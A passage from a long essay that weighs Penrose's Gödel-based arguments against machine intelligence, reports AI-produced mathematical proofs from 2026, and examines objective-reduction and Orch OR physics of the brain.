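Penrose's book also contained errors. He wrote, for instance, that adding G(F) to a consistent system F always gives another consistent system, which Feferman shows is false. If we add to PA the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the result is consistent, because PA can't refute that axiom. But if we then add the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system, we can prove that the system is consistent, and therefore that PA is too, which contradicts the axiom. Feferman found several slips of this kind but didn't think they undermined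 Penrose's case by themselves.

Penrose accepted the corrections and held that such errors don't matter to his argument, because mathematicians can correct them. He was describing what people can establish in principle, when they have enough time and check their work. He warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, nearly all of science would collapse too.

A computer program can contradict itself and still be reliable on some subjects. In most formal logics a single contradiction lets one prove anything, but a program doesn't have to draw every conclusion that follows from its mistakes. McDermott describes a program that contradicts itself on every topic except the shape of the earth, where it is always right. A mathematician or a machine could likewise be wrong about some remote question in set theory and still be reliable in the mathematics used to design bridges.

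Penrose tried to show that a computer's errors could be removed too. He imagined robots that mark some of their conclusions as "unassailable". If the remaining errors came from chance, one could run a huge number of copies and accept the majority's conclusions. The result would be a sound system, to which Gödel's theorem would apply. McDermott replied that mathematicians need teachers, colleagues and reasons to be interested in a problem, so each copy would have to include a whole simulated society. Nobody would have reason to be certain that the majority opinion of such societies was always true.

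Penrose concedes that actual mathematicians, and even the whole mathematical community, may fall well short of his ideal. He asks how they could approach it if they were only computers. But a program can approach an ideal that no program can reach, as the computable versions of AIXI do. General intelligence requires matching real mathematicians, who are sometimes wrong.

### Could we know which program we are?

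Even if our mathematical reasoning is sound, it might follow a program that nobody could recognise as sound. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew this conclusion from Lucas's argument in the 1960s. He reasoned that if he was a Turing machine, there was something about himself he couldn't know. In a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Putnam objected that a program describing our abilities might be far too complicated for anyone to judge whether it was sound.

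*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) explains how we could reason every day by rules we cannot check. Penrose had argued that we could examine our system's axioms and rules and see that each was correct, since we would hardly rely on rules we found dubious. But a program that simulated a mathematician's brain wouldn't look like a list of axioms. It would take in a statement, run a vast simulation of neurons and eventually answer yes or no. Any such program can be converted into a formal system, but its rules might be as complicated as the brain itself, which could leave us unable to check them.

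The first of Penrose's two replies was about evolution. He argued that a program that captured all of human mathematics would have to settle questions that go beyond ZF, an ability that was no use to our remote ancestors. He concluded that natural selection must have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which people later applied to mathematics. Aaronson reports that in 2016 Penrose suggested relying on this argument instead of Gödel's theorem.

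A general capacity plausibly evolved before anyone did mathematics. Similarly, people can read, although their distant ancestors had no books. But the general capacity could be, for example, a computable way of learning from experience and testing ideas for contradictions. Penrose also claims that the capacity isn't computable, but evolution gives no reason to believe that.

Penrose's second reply was that engineers who built a robot mathematician would know how they had built it, even if the finished robot was too complicated to understand. They could work out a formal system from the building procedure. The robot could then study the procedure, conclude that the system was sound, and see that the system's Gödel sentence was true, even though the system couldn't prove it.

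Someone can know how a system was built without knowing that it is always right. A programmer can know every line of the code that trained a network and still have no proof that all its answers will be true. Similarly, McDermott says that if someone showed him a program and convinced him that it described his mind, he would conclude that the program made mistakes.

### Penrose's second argument

Chalmers thought that most critics had overlooked a better argument near the end of the same chapter. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a system and find it sound. "I am F" is shorthand here for the claim that F captures every method of mathematical proof available to human beings. In Penrose's 1996 version, a mathematician reasons as follows:

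1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. By Gödel's theorem, G(F′) is true and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just derived G(F′) by using my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ contains exactly those methods and that supposition, so F′ should be able to derive it as well.
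6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers's own version starts from "I *know* that I am F", so its conclusion is only that I couldn't know which system I am. He thought even that would be awkward for AI, because neuroscientists could then never discover the program behind our reasoning. Penrose made the stronger claim that there is no such program.

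Chalmers found the problem in the second step, where the mathematician is certain of her own soundness. Following a suggestion from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without assuming anything about computers.

A reasoner who can do basic arithmetic, knows what she believes, and is certain that she is consistent can reason her way into a contradiction. Using Gödel's technique, she constructs a sentence G that is true exactly when she doesn't believe it. She reasons that if she believed G, she would also believe that she believed it, so she would believe that G was false, and her beliefs would be inconsistent. Since she is certain that she is consistent, she concludes that she doesn't believe G. She sees that this makes G true, so she comes to believe G, which contradicts her conclusion that she doesn't.

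The contradiction in Penrose's argument arises whether or not the reasoner is a program, so Chalmers concluded that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption. Chalmers instead rejected the assumption that we can be completely certain our reasoning is sound, though it may well be sound.

Penrose answered that the trouble comes from letting the reasoner make claims about everything, including her own beliefs. He said that his argument needed her to be sound only about statements of the form "this program never halts". His example was an oracle that asserts all the true statements of this form and nothing else. It can "believe" in its own soundness without contradiction, because the sentence that would cause trouble is not about an ordinary program, so the oracle never has to assert it.

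The example shows that confidence in one's own soundness isn't always contradictory. But such confidence is safe for the oracle because the oracle isn't a program. If the reasoner is a program and knows which one, her Gödel sentence is a statement about an ordinary program, and she could assert it, but using her confidence to derive it would lead her into error. A sound program would therefore have to do without that confidence, at least when reasoning about its own code. Penrose needs to show that people can rely on it safely, and the oracle example can't show this unless we already assume that people are not programs.

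Penrose also accepts a consequence that strengthens Chalmers's suspicion. The same reasoning would show that human understanding goes beyond a computer with a halting oracle, a computer with a stronger oracle, and so on through a very long series. Penrose concludes that understanding must be very mysterious. One could instead conclude that an argument ruling out so many different systems, computable or not, has little to do with computation.

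### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that the mind can never solve. He meant problems about whether certain equations have whole-number solutions.

Suppose that some machine produces exactly the statements of arithmetic that people could ever prove, and that all of them are true. The machine's Gödel sentence is then true, but the machine doesn't produce it, so people could never prove it. They could never disprove it either, because it is true. If no such machine exists, the mind surpasses every machine.

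Koellner reports that Gödel thought both alternatives counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every finite machine, it seems to be more than the brain, which has a finite number of neurons and connections. If some problems are unsolvable, mathematics seems not to be our creation, because a creator, in Gödel's view, must know all the properties of what he creates. The second inference is doubtful, since people invented chess and nobody knows how a game would end if both sides played perfectly.

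The logician George Boolos doubted that the first alternative was clear. He wrote that a Turing machine might represent a mind in many different ways, and that it isn't obvious what it would mean for a mind to *be* a Turing machine.

In the 1980s another logician, William Reinhardt, made part of this precise. He added a symbol K, read as "it is knowable that", to the language of arithmetic. In his theory, whatever is knowable is true, anything that follows from knowable statements is knowable, and these principles are themselves knowable. He then compared two claims:

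- There is a particular machine, and I can know that it produces exactly what I can know.
- I can know that some machine or other produces exactly what I can know.

Claiming to know which machine you are is different from claiming to know only that you are some machine, just as knowing who stole a painting is different from knowing that somebody did. Reinhardt proved that the first claim leads to a contradiction, for reasons like those in Penrose's first argument. He conjectured that the second does not, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. So an idealised mathematician whose knowledge was never wrong could know that she was a machine, but not which one.

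This mathematician can also know that whatever she knows is true. She avoids Chalmers's contradiction because Reinhardt's language cannot express "I cannot know this sentence". Carlson's result shows that these principles about knowledge don't rule out people being machines, though it doesn't show that people are machines.

Koellner uses these results to argue that we can prove Gödel's disjunction once we state the assumptions exactly, but that Lucas's and Penrose's arguments for its first half fail. Gödel's theorem does show that I can't be a machine that I know to be both sound and identical to me, but it is easy to wrongly conclude from this that I can't be a machine at all. In a companion paper, Koellner concludes that Penrose's second argument, which needs a richer theory of truth, also fails.

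### Can arithmetic verify its own consistency?

Artemov (2026) claims in *Provability of Consistency* that PA can verify its own consistency, which both sides have assumed is impossible. He says this "dismantles" the argument of Lucas and Penrose.

Artemov accepts Gödel's second theorem, that PA cannot prove Con(PA), the single formula "for every *x*, *x* is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1". But he thinks this formula is stronger than what we mean by consistency. PA has unintended interpretations with extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and in some of them one of these extra numbers counts as the code of a proof that 0 = 1. No extra number corresponds to a real proof, because a real proof has finitely many lines.

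Artemov therefore replaces the formula with an endless series of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1, 1 is not the code of such a proof, and so on. He proves the whole series with a "selector proof", which consists of a program that takes any number and constructs a proof in PA of the statement about that number, and a single proof in PA that the program always succeeds.

The program works because every proof is finite, so its formulas have a maximum complexity. PA can't define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can define truth for formulas up to any given level of complexity. For each proof, the program uses a definition that covers all the formulas in that proof. It then shows that the axioms in the proof are true and that each step leads from truths to truths, so the last line can't be 0 = 1, which is false.

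PA thus proves that, for every number, PA has a proof that this number isn't the code of a contradiction. To derive Con(PA) from this, PA would also have to prove that all these proofs have true conclusions, and it can't. Artemov accepts that Gödel's theorem rules out any version in which a fixed, finite set of PA's axioms is enough for every case.

A selector proof by itself isn't a reason to trust PA, as one of Artemov's own examples shows. In it, a different program checks whether a number is the code of a proof that 0 = 1. If it isn't, the program writes out the check as a proof of that. If it is, PA is contradictory and anything follows, so the program can still prove that the number isn't such a code. PA can verify that this program always produces a proof, but the program would do so even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov excludes programs like this by requiring that the formal proof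 of consistency be based on an ordinary, informal one, so most of the reassurance comes from the informal proof.

Other logicians have taken up the technical idea. Elijah Gadsby has studied the general properties of selector proofs, and Harald Grobner has extended the method to other theories, including ZF. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA can't give a selector proof of the consistency of any theory that includes both PA and Con(PA). This work doesn't settle whether Artemov's series expresses consistency better than Gödel's formula does. Reference works such as the *Encyclopædia Britannica* still present the second theorem as showing that a system can't prove its own consistency.

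Even if Artemov is right about what consistency means, Lucas could repeat his argument with the original formula, Con(PA), which is still a true statement that PA can't prove and that most mathematicians accept. But mathematicians have no general way of recognising which systems are consistent. This undermines Lucas's argument, and it was clear before anyone studied selector proofs.

### From understanding to awareness

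None of these arguments involves qualia. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose connects them to consciousness by also claiming that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. He infers that if no program can imitate mathematical understanding, the brain activity behind awareness can't be computable either. A computer would then lack the awareness that intelligence requires. Penrose looks for the noncomputable physics in the collapse of quantum states.

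Penrose acknowledges that he has argued for a noncomputable ingredient only in understanding. He believes qualia and free will need one too, and expects an explanation of understanding to shed light on them. McDermott objects that this treats insight, awareness and free will as a single thing, and asks what it implies about five-year-olds, who can't follow Gödel's proof but do feel pain when they fall over. Penrose could answer that a child already has the general capacity that a mathematician later uses. But his argument is about judging whether formal systems are sound, which children don't do.

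For the same reason, Penrose's conclusion is hard to extend to the necessity premise. Even if people could recognise the truth of Gödel sentences that no program could reach, most capable people never think about such sentences. According to Feferman, logicians have shown that most everyday mathematics fits into relatively weak formal systems. All the mathematics that scientists use appears to fit into a system no harder to justify than PA. A machine limited to such a system could still, in principle, prove what an engineer or a physicist needs.

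Feferman, who finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, gives a different reason for doubting machines. Mathematicians find proofs using hunches, experience and an understanding of what the symbols mean, rather than by listing every theorem until the right one turns up, and he thinks machines can't share that understanding. But a program doesn't have to list theorems either. It can also make guesses and drop the ones that fail, and we can test whether it finds good proofs this way.

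Penrose thought that sensitive enough questioning would eventually expose almost any computer that lacked understanding. He pointed to a set of chess problems by William Hartston and David Norwood, some designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, and others the reverse. The results separated the people from the computers almost completely. Panigrahy and Sharan note that many chess engines still misjudge certain positions that human experts find fairly easy, but they attribute this to the narrow way the engines work. A position that is hard for a program built only to search through moves may be easy for a program that works differently.

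## What does the mathematics done by AI systems show?

If Penrose is right, no program has a mathematician's full ability to see what is true. Even then, a computer with unlimited time could find a proof of any theorem that has one by searching through every possible text. A computer's proof of a very hard theorem would therefore not by itself refute him.

Penrose holds that computers lack understanding, and he expected this to show in tasks where calculation isn't enough. His argument doesn't establish which tasks those are or how much calculation can achieve.

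### Chess positions as a test of understanding

*Shadows of the Mind* includes a chess position in which White's pawns form an unbroken wall across the board. Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop, but these pieces can't get through, so White can draw by moving the king back and forth behind the wall. Most players see this quickly. Deep Thought, one of the strongest chess computers of its day, was playing White and captured a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall and left it in a losing position.

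In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a similar puzzle, which chess programs rated as a win for Black although White can draw. A program that makes this mistake may still draw, since it only has to keep choosing safe king moves. Programs still misjudge some positions, but they now play far better than any person.

People composed these positions to defeat a particular kind of program. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a fairer test, because most of them were posed before the programs existed.

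### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he thought especially difficult and interesting. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research group Epoch AI describes testing five AI models on them. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language whose checker tests every step.

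OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five. In total, the attempts cost more than $220,000. One disproof was found in all six attempts at that problem, while most of the unsolved problems had two to five failed attempts each.

The models had no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Nobody knew a solution to any of the problems in August 2026, so Astra can't have copied one. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. Many of those solutions came from one OpenAI release of over 700 proofs in October.

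The score of two may understate what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean is itself a lot of work. One earlier AI proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. But AI companies say little about their failed attempts, so a test with fixed conditions gives a better idea of how often the systems succeed. Epoch AI concluded that AI breakthroughs in mathematics are "real but still fairly uncommon".

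### The unit distance problem

The 18-page proof concerned another of Erdős's problems, from 1946. The goal is to place *n* points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart. A 3 × 3 grid with a spacing of 1 has 12 such pairs. In a large grid with the same spacing, each point away from the edges has four others at distance 1. If we shrink the spacing to 1/5, it has 12. Four of these are five steps along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps one way and four the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/65, each point has 36.

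With grids like these, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs would stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* was large enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. Nine mathematicians explained and simplified the proof (Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*). It works roughly like this:

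1. We can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős stayed within this number system and used more and more prime numbers to find steps of equal length. The spacing of 1/65 works well because 65 is 5 × 13.
2. The model's proof instead fixes the primes and uses an endless series of larger number systems. In the system of size *f*, each number has *f* coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in a plane.
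3. Take all the numbers in a region of fixed width and keep only one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane. The proof uses steps that have length 1 in every coordinate, so they still have length 1 in the plane.
4. As *f* grows, the number of points and the number of steps both grow exponentially. Suppose there were 1,024^*f* points and each had 2^*f* partners at distance 1. Then each of *N* points would have *N*^0.1 partners, and the number of pairs would grow like *N*^1.1.
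5. For this to work, the points mustn't become too sparse as *f* grows, and the fixed primes must keep supplying enough steps. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in the 1960s provides suitable number systems.

The proof guarantees an exponent much closer to 1 than the one in this example. One choice of numbers in the simplified version gives about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute the conjecture. Nobody knows the best possible exponent.

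### What the model contributed

People supplied the problem and the theory behind the proof, and researchers at OpenAI used another AI tool to improve the write-up. But according to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematical argument in one go. The mathematicians then checked and simplified it. Will Sawin, for example, noticed that one prime was enough, where the model had used several.

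The main idea was to use a series of larger and larger number systems, and there were good reasons not to try it. Sawin explains that the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to switch to another fixed number system, but every such system gives essentially the same bound. Those results give no reason to expect that a series of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using larger and larger systems, but he found the idea daunting because it often fails.

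The record of the model's reasoning shows that it tried many ideas quickly, mostly in search of a counterexample, and then worked methodically once it found the right idea. Bloom attributes its success to patience and wide technical knowledge. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the mathematicians who studied the model's proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one. She adds that they had no particular reason to look. If she is right, the model did nothing beyond human ability. But the result still bears on the necessity premise, because a program did what very good mathematicians do.

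### Larger claims and harder checking

Later in 2026, AI companies announced solutions to more famous problems, with proofs that were much harder for people to read.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time under the standard equations of fluid motion. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. About 10,000 copies of a model worked together and reached the proof 88 hours after the project began. Staff gave them more guidance than in the unit distance case. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, moved more copies onto it when it looked promising, and passed useful findings between groups. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed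 the approach.

OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version didn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So the result still seems sound, but the Lean check doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct.

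The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that helps describe how prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. The communities had confirmed that the code states the right hypothesis and had run several independently written proof checkers. Two of these checkers have been proved never to accept a false proof, but that guarantee relies on set theory. People still have to trust some axioms, as they do with ordinary proofs.

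Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was publishing the argument before mastering the mathematics around it (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The argument is therefore good evidence of what a mathematician and a computer can do together, but weaker evidence of what a computer can do alone.

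Other claims have been checked less. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which nobody outside their team had checked when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared. OpenAI says that a model has solved half of another famous problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics is mathematically well defined. Five physicists chosen by the company accepted this after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but they said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had not released that proof when Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* came out.

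Some earlier claims were wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it had found solutions that were already in print. Wood warns that the published successes don't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong.

Research also involves judging what is worth doing, which Lean can't check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems two questions from real research projects. The researchers behind those projects rejected both resulting papers.

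### What computers' success implies

All these systems run on ordinary digital computers, so their work on the unit distance problem shows that a computable process can solve a famous open problem. This weakens the necessity premise for that kind of task. Something computable must also have guided the model towards its 18-page proof, because a blind search through all possible texts would not have reached it in the lifetime of the universe. This is evidence against the view, which one could have held, that checking a proof is mechanical but choosing which idea to try takes noncomputable insight. Feferman, for example, doubted that machines could share the understanding that guides mathematicians to proofs.

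Astra's failures don't support the premise either, since no person had solved those problems when Epoch AI chose them.

The successes don't show that human insight is computable, because a mathematician and a program might reach the same proof by different processes, and the mathematician's might be noncomputable. They also don't answer Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. Everything that Lean accepts follows from fixed axioms and rules, so a program could in principle list it all. Finally, they don't show that the systems understand mathematics. Searle argued that a program could produce correct Chinese without understanding it, and his objection applies equally to correct proofs.

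They also cover only part of what capable people do. Gowers points out that besides solving problems, mathematicians build theories and ask new questions, though he expects AI to become good at these soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, raises the possibility that a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

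### Is the insight borrowed?

A defender of Penrose can reply that these systems get their insight from the centuries of human mathematics they learned from, and that if noncomputable minds produced that mathematics, the computers are only rearranging the results. This reply has some merit, because the unit distance proof depends on work by Golod and Shafarevich, and the Navier–Stokes proof on an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed.

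Human mathematicians also learn from earlier ones, and we don't discount Sawin's work because he had read Golod and Shafarevich. A defender of the argument against machine intelligence can answer that new ideas still have to start somewhere. But a computer that has learned from human mathematics is still computable hardware, because the texts are finite data. If it performs as well as a capable person, it is generally intelligent by the performance definition, wherever its ideas came from. The defender's reply helps the argument only if borrowing limits what the computer can do, for example by leaving it unable to find new ideas once it has used up the old ones.

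One way to test for such a limit is to give AI systems problems whose solutions they can't look up. *First Proof*, a challenge from February 2026, used ten research problems whose solutions the organisers had not yet published, and AI systems solved a few of them. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes an experiment in which a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the unit distance problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds of exploration, it arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. In both tests, the models could still borrow methods from their training data. A stricter test would be to train a model only on mathematics from before a certain year and see whether it finds ideas that people had later.

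A stricter test would give a program nothing but axioms and a proof checker. DeepMind's AlphaZero did something similar in chess in 2017, when it started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. If a program learned research mathematics this way, its insight would not have come from human proofs.

The literature can also mislead a system that relies on it. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found a mathematical object that could not exist according to an influential 1996 paper. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. The system may have borrowed other ideas from the literature, but it did not adopt the paper's conclusion.

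Gowers suggests judging a proof by how many hints an expert would need to find it. Each yes-or-no hint doubles the number of combinations that someone without the hints would have to try. He guesses that the unit distance proof needs fairly few, starting with "look for a counterexample". He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of a related Erdős problem would need many more, because it used several ideas with no obvious connection to the question. If AI systems only ever found proofs that need few hints, that would suggest a limit, but Gowers expects them to go further.

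The Riemann proof may provide some evidence. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If mathematicians find either in the 17 million lines, and the record shows that it came from Claude, the borrowing reply will be much harder to defend. So far, according to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and too rough to tell whether it contains such ideas.

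## Is there noncomputable physics in the brain?

If people can do something that no program can, some process in the brain must make it possible. Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that mathematicians have such an ability, and infers that the brain relies on physics that no computer can simulate. Nobody has observed physics of this kind, in the brain or anywhere else.

### Why Penrose needs new physics

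Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and other very small things, may seem strange enough to supply the noncomputable physics Penrose needs. A particle that can be in either of two places can also be in a superposition, which combines both possibilities and attaches a number to each. Describing *n* such particles takes 2^*n* numbers, one for each arrangement. Fifty particles take about 10¹⁵ numbers, and 300 take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

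The Schrödinger equation determines how the quantum state of a group of particles changes, and a program can calculate the changes to any desired precision. When someone measures the particles, quantum mechanics gives a probability for each result. A program can calculate these probabilities and pick a result at random. Random choices don't let a machine compute anything it couldn't compute without them, so a computer could in principle simulate a brain that obeyed quantum mechanics in its present form.

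The simulation might be extremely slow. Aaronson writes in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* that some ideas about quantum gravity imply that an ordinary computer could simulate the whole observable universe to high precision in about 2^(10^122) steps. That number is finite, though, and Penrose needs a process that no computer could simulate in any finite number of steps.

Penrose looks for noncomputable physics in measurement, where quantum mechanics has a gap. The Schrödinger equation never picks out a single result. If we apply it to the measuring device as well as the particle, the device ends up in a superposition of having recorded each result. The physicist Hugh Everett accepted this and concluded that every result occurs, each in its own branch of the world. Aaronson reports that Penrose agrees with Everett about what the theory implies, but finds the conclusion so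 absurd that he thinks the theory must be incomplete.

### Objective reduction

Penrose's addition to quantum mechanics is called objective reduction. "Reduction" is another word for the collapse of a superposition into one of its possibilities, and "objective" means that it happens by itself, without an observer. Mass curves spacetime, so an object in two places at once would curve it in two ways at once. Penrose argues that such a combination is unstable. The physicist Lajos Diósi had independently reached the same estimate of how long it lasts:

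*τ* ≈ *ħ* / *E*

Here *τ* is the typical time before collapse, and *ħ* is a constant of quantum mechanics, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. *E* is a gravitational self-energy, which measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. In the form Diósi uses, it is

*E* = (*G*/2) ∬ *δρ*(**r**) *δρ*(**r′**) / |**r** − **r′**| d³**r** d³**r′**

To calculate *E*, we subtract one arrangement's density from the other's at every point, which gives *δρ*. For each pair of points, we multiply the two values of *δρ* and divide by the distance between the points. We then add up the results and multiply by half the gravitational constant *G*. Heavier objects generally have a larger *E* and collapse sooner.

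Penrose and colleagues proposed testing the formula with a tiny mirror weighing about 10⁻¹² kilograms. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues calculated that a superposition of this mirror in two places would last between 0.002 and 0.013 seconds. If it lasts 0.01 seconds, *E* is only about 10⁻³² joules. Physicists have put rubidium atoms into superpositions half a metre wide, but each atom is about seven trillion times lighter than the mirror, so gravity would take far too long to have a noticeable effect. Nobody has kept a heavy enough object in a superposition for long enough to check the formula directly.

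### Where noncomputability enters

This formula is computable. Given the two arrangements of mass, a program can calculate *E* and the collapse time. But the formula doesn't determine where the mirror ends up, which is a matter of chance in standard quantum mechanics. Penrose conjectures that a better theory would replace the chance with something noncomputable.

Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, point out that Penrose has proposed a collapse time but no law for how the collapse unfolds. Diósi did propose one. In his version the collapses are random, so a computer with a source of random numbers could simulate them.

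The 2025 review *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* describes noncomputability as a founding assumption of Penrose's theory of consciousness. Penrose assumes it because of his argument about mathematicians, which relies on Gödel's theorem. The physics of collapse doesn't independently support the assumption. Someone who rejects the argument from Gödel's theorem could still accept objective reduction and expect the outcomes to be random.

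### An underground test of collapse

In Diósi's version, random collapses would constantly jostle every particle, and charged particles give off radiation when jostled. Physicists can look for this radiation without creating a large superposition. Donadi and colleagues did so at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks nearly all cosmic rays. Their detector was a germanium crystal eight centimetres across, surrounded by copper and lead.

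The expected amount of radiation depends on R₀, the length over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. Some spreading is necessary because a mass at a single point would have infinite self-energy and collapse instantly. Penrose's approach takes R₀ from how much the position of an atomic nucleus varies, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in cold germanium.

For this detector, the expected number of photons was about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ cubic metres divided by R₀³. With Penrose's length, that comes to roughly 144,000 photons over the 62-day experiment. The detector registered 576 in the relevant energy range, and a simulation of ordinary background radiation had predicted 506. Donadi and colleagues concluded that R₀ must be at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's length. XENONnT, a dark matter detector, has since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

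The Gran Sasso experiment excluded the combination of Diósi's random dynamics with Penrose's length. It didn't test the formula for the collapse time, and Penrose's own argument doesn't predict any radiation. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and others from the original team, say it is an overstatement to treat the result as a refutation of gravity-related collapse in general, as some later discussions did.

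Penrose's proposal has therefore not been ruled out, but this is partly because it is less specific than Diósi's. Even a successful direct test would not settle whether the collapse is noncomputable. If the mirror collapsed after a hundredth of a second, that would confirm the formula. Physicists would then have to record where the mirror ended up over many runs, and a record with no visible pattern would fit Diósi's random collapses as well as Penrose's noncomputable ones.

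### Orchestrated objective reduction

Objective reduction concerns matter in general. To connect it with the mind, Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. Hameroff had long suspected that microtubules process information. Microtubules are hollow tubes inside cells, about 25 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across and made of a protein called tubulin. They help cells keep their shape, and neurons also use them to transport materials.

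According to Orch OR, many tubulins enter a shared superposition, which lasts until gravity makes it collapse. Each collapse is a moment of experience and influences when neurons fire. The neuron's biology "orchestrates" the collapses into an organised sequence, whereas in other matter they happen haphazardly.

Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describe how the proposed collapse times and tubulin counts have changed. In 1996 Hameroff and Penrose set the collapse time at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second that researchers associate with consciousness. The formula then requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in one superposition, out of roughly 10¹⁹ in the whole brain. Later versions also allow much faster collapses, such as 10⁻⁷ seconds, which requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins.

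Ten million collapses per second is far faster than any known brain rhythm. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that slower rhythms arise as beats between vibrations of slightly different frequencies, much as notes of 440 and 442 cycles per second played together swell and fade twice a second.

Ma and Wang object that the theory doesn't explain why a particular collapse should feel like seeing red rather than blue. Its supporters reply that qualia, or simple precursors of them, are already part of the geometry of spacetime, and that a collapse gives the brain access to them. This reply adds an assumption to the theory and doesn't yet specify which geometry goes with which colour.

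### How long could a superposition last in a neuron?

Surrounding molecules constantly disturb a superposition in living tissue. This process, called decoherence, soon makes the superposition behave like an ordinary mixture of possibilities. For Orch OR to work, the tubulins must stay in superposition long enough for gravity to act.

In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that he had used the wrong distance. According to *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024), Tegmark assumed the two positions in the superposition were tens of nanometres apart, whereas Orch OR puts them about a femtometre apart, roughly the size of a particle in an atomic nucleus. With that and other changes, Hagan and colleagues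 calculated a time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

Even the longer of these times is 250 times too short for the original collapse time of 25 milliseconds. It is long enough for a collapse after 10⁻⁷ seconds, but that version needs 50,000 times as many tubulins in a single superposition, and the brain would have to protect all of them from disturbance at once.

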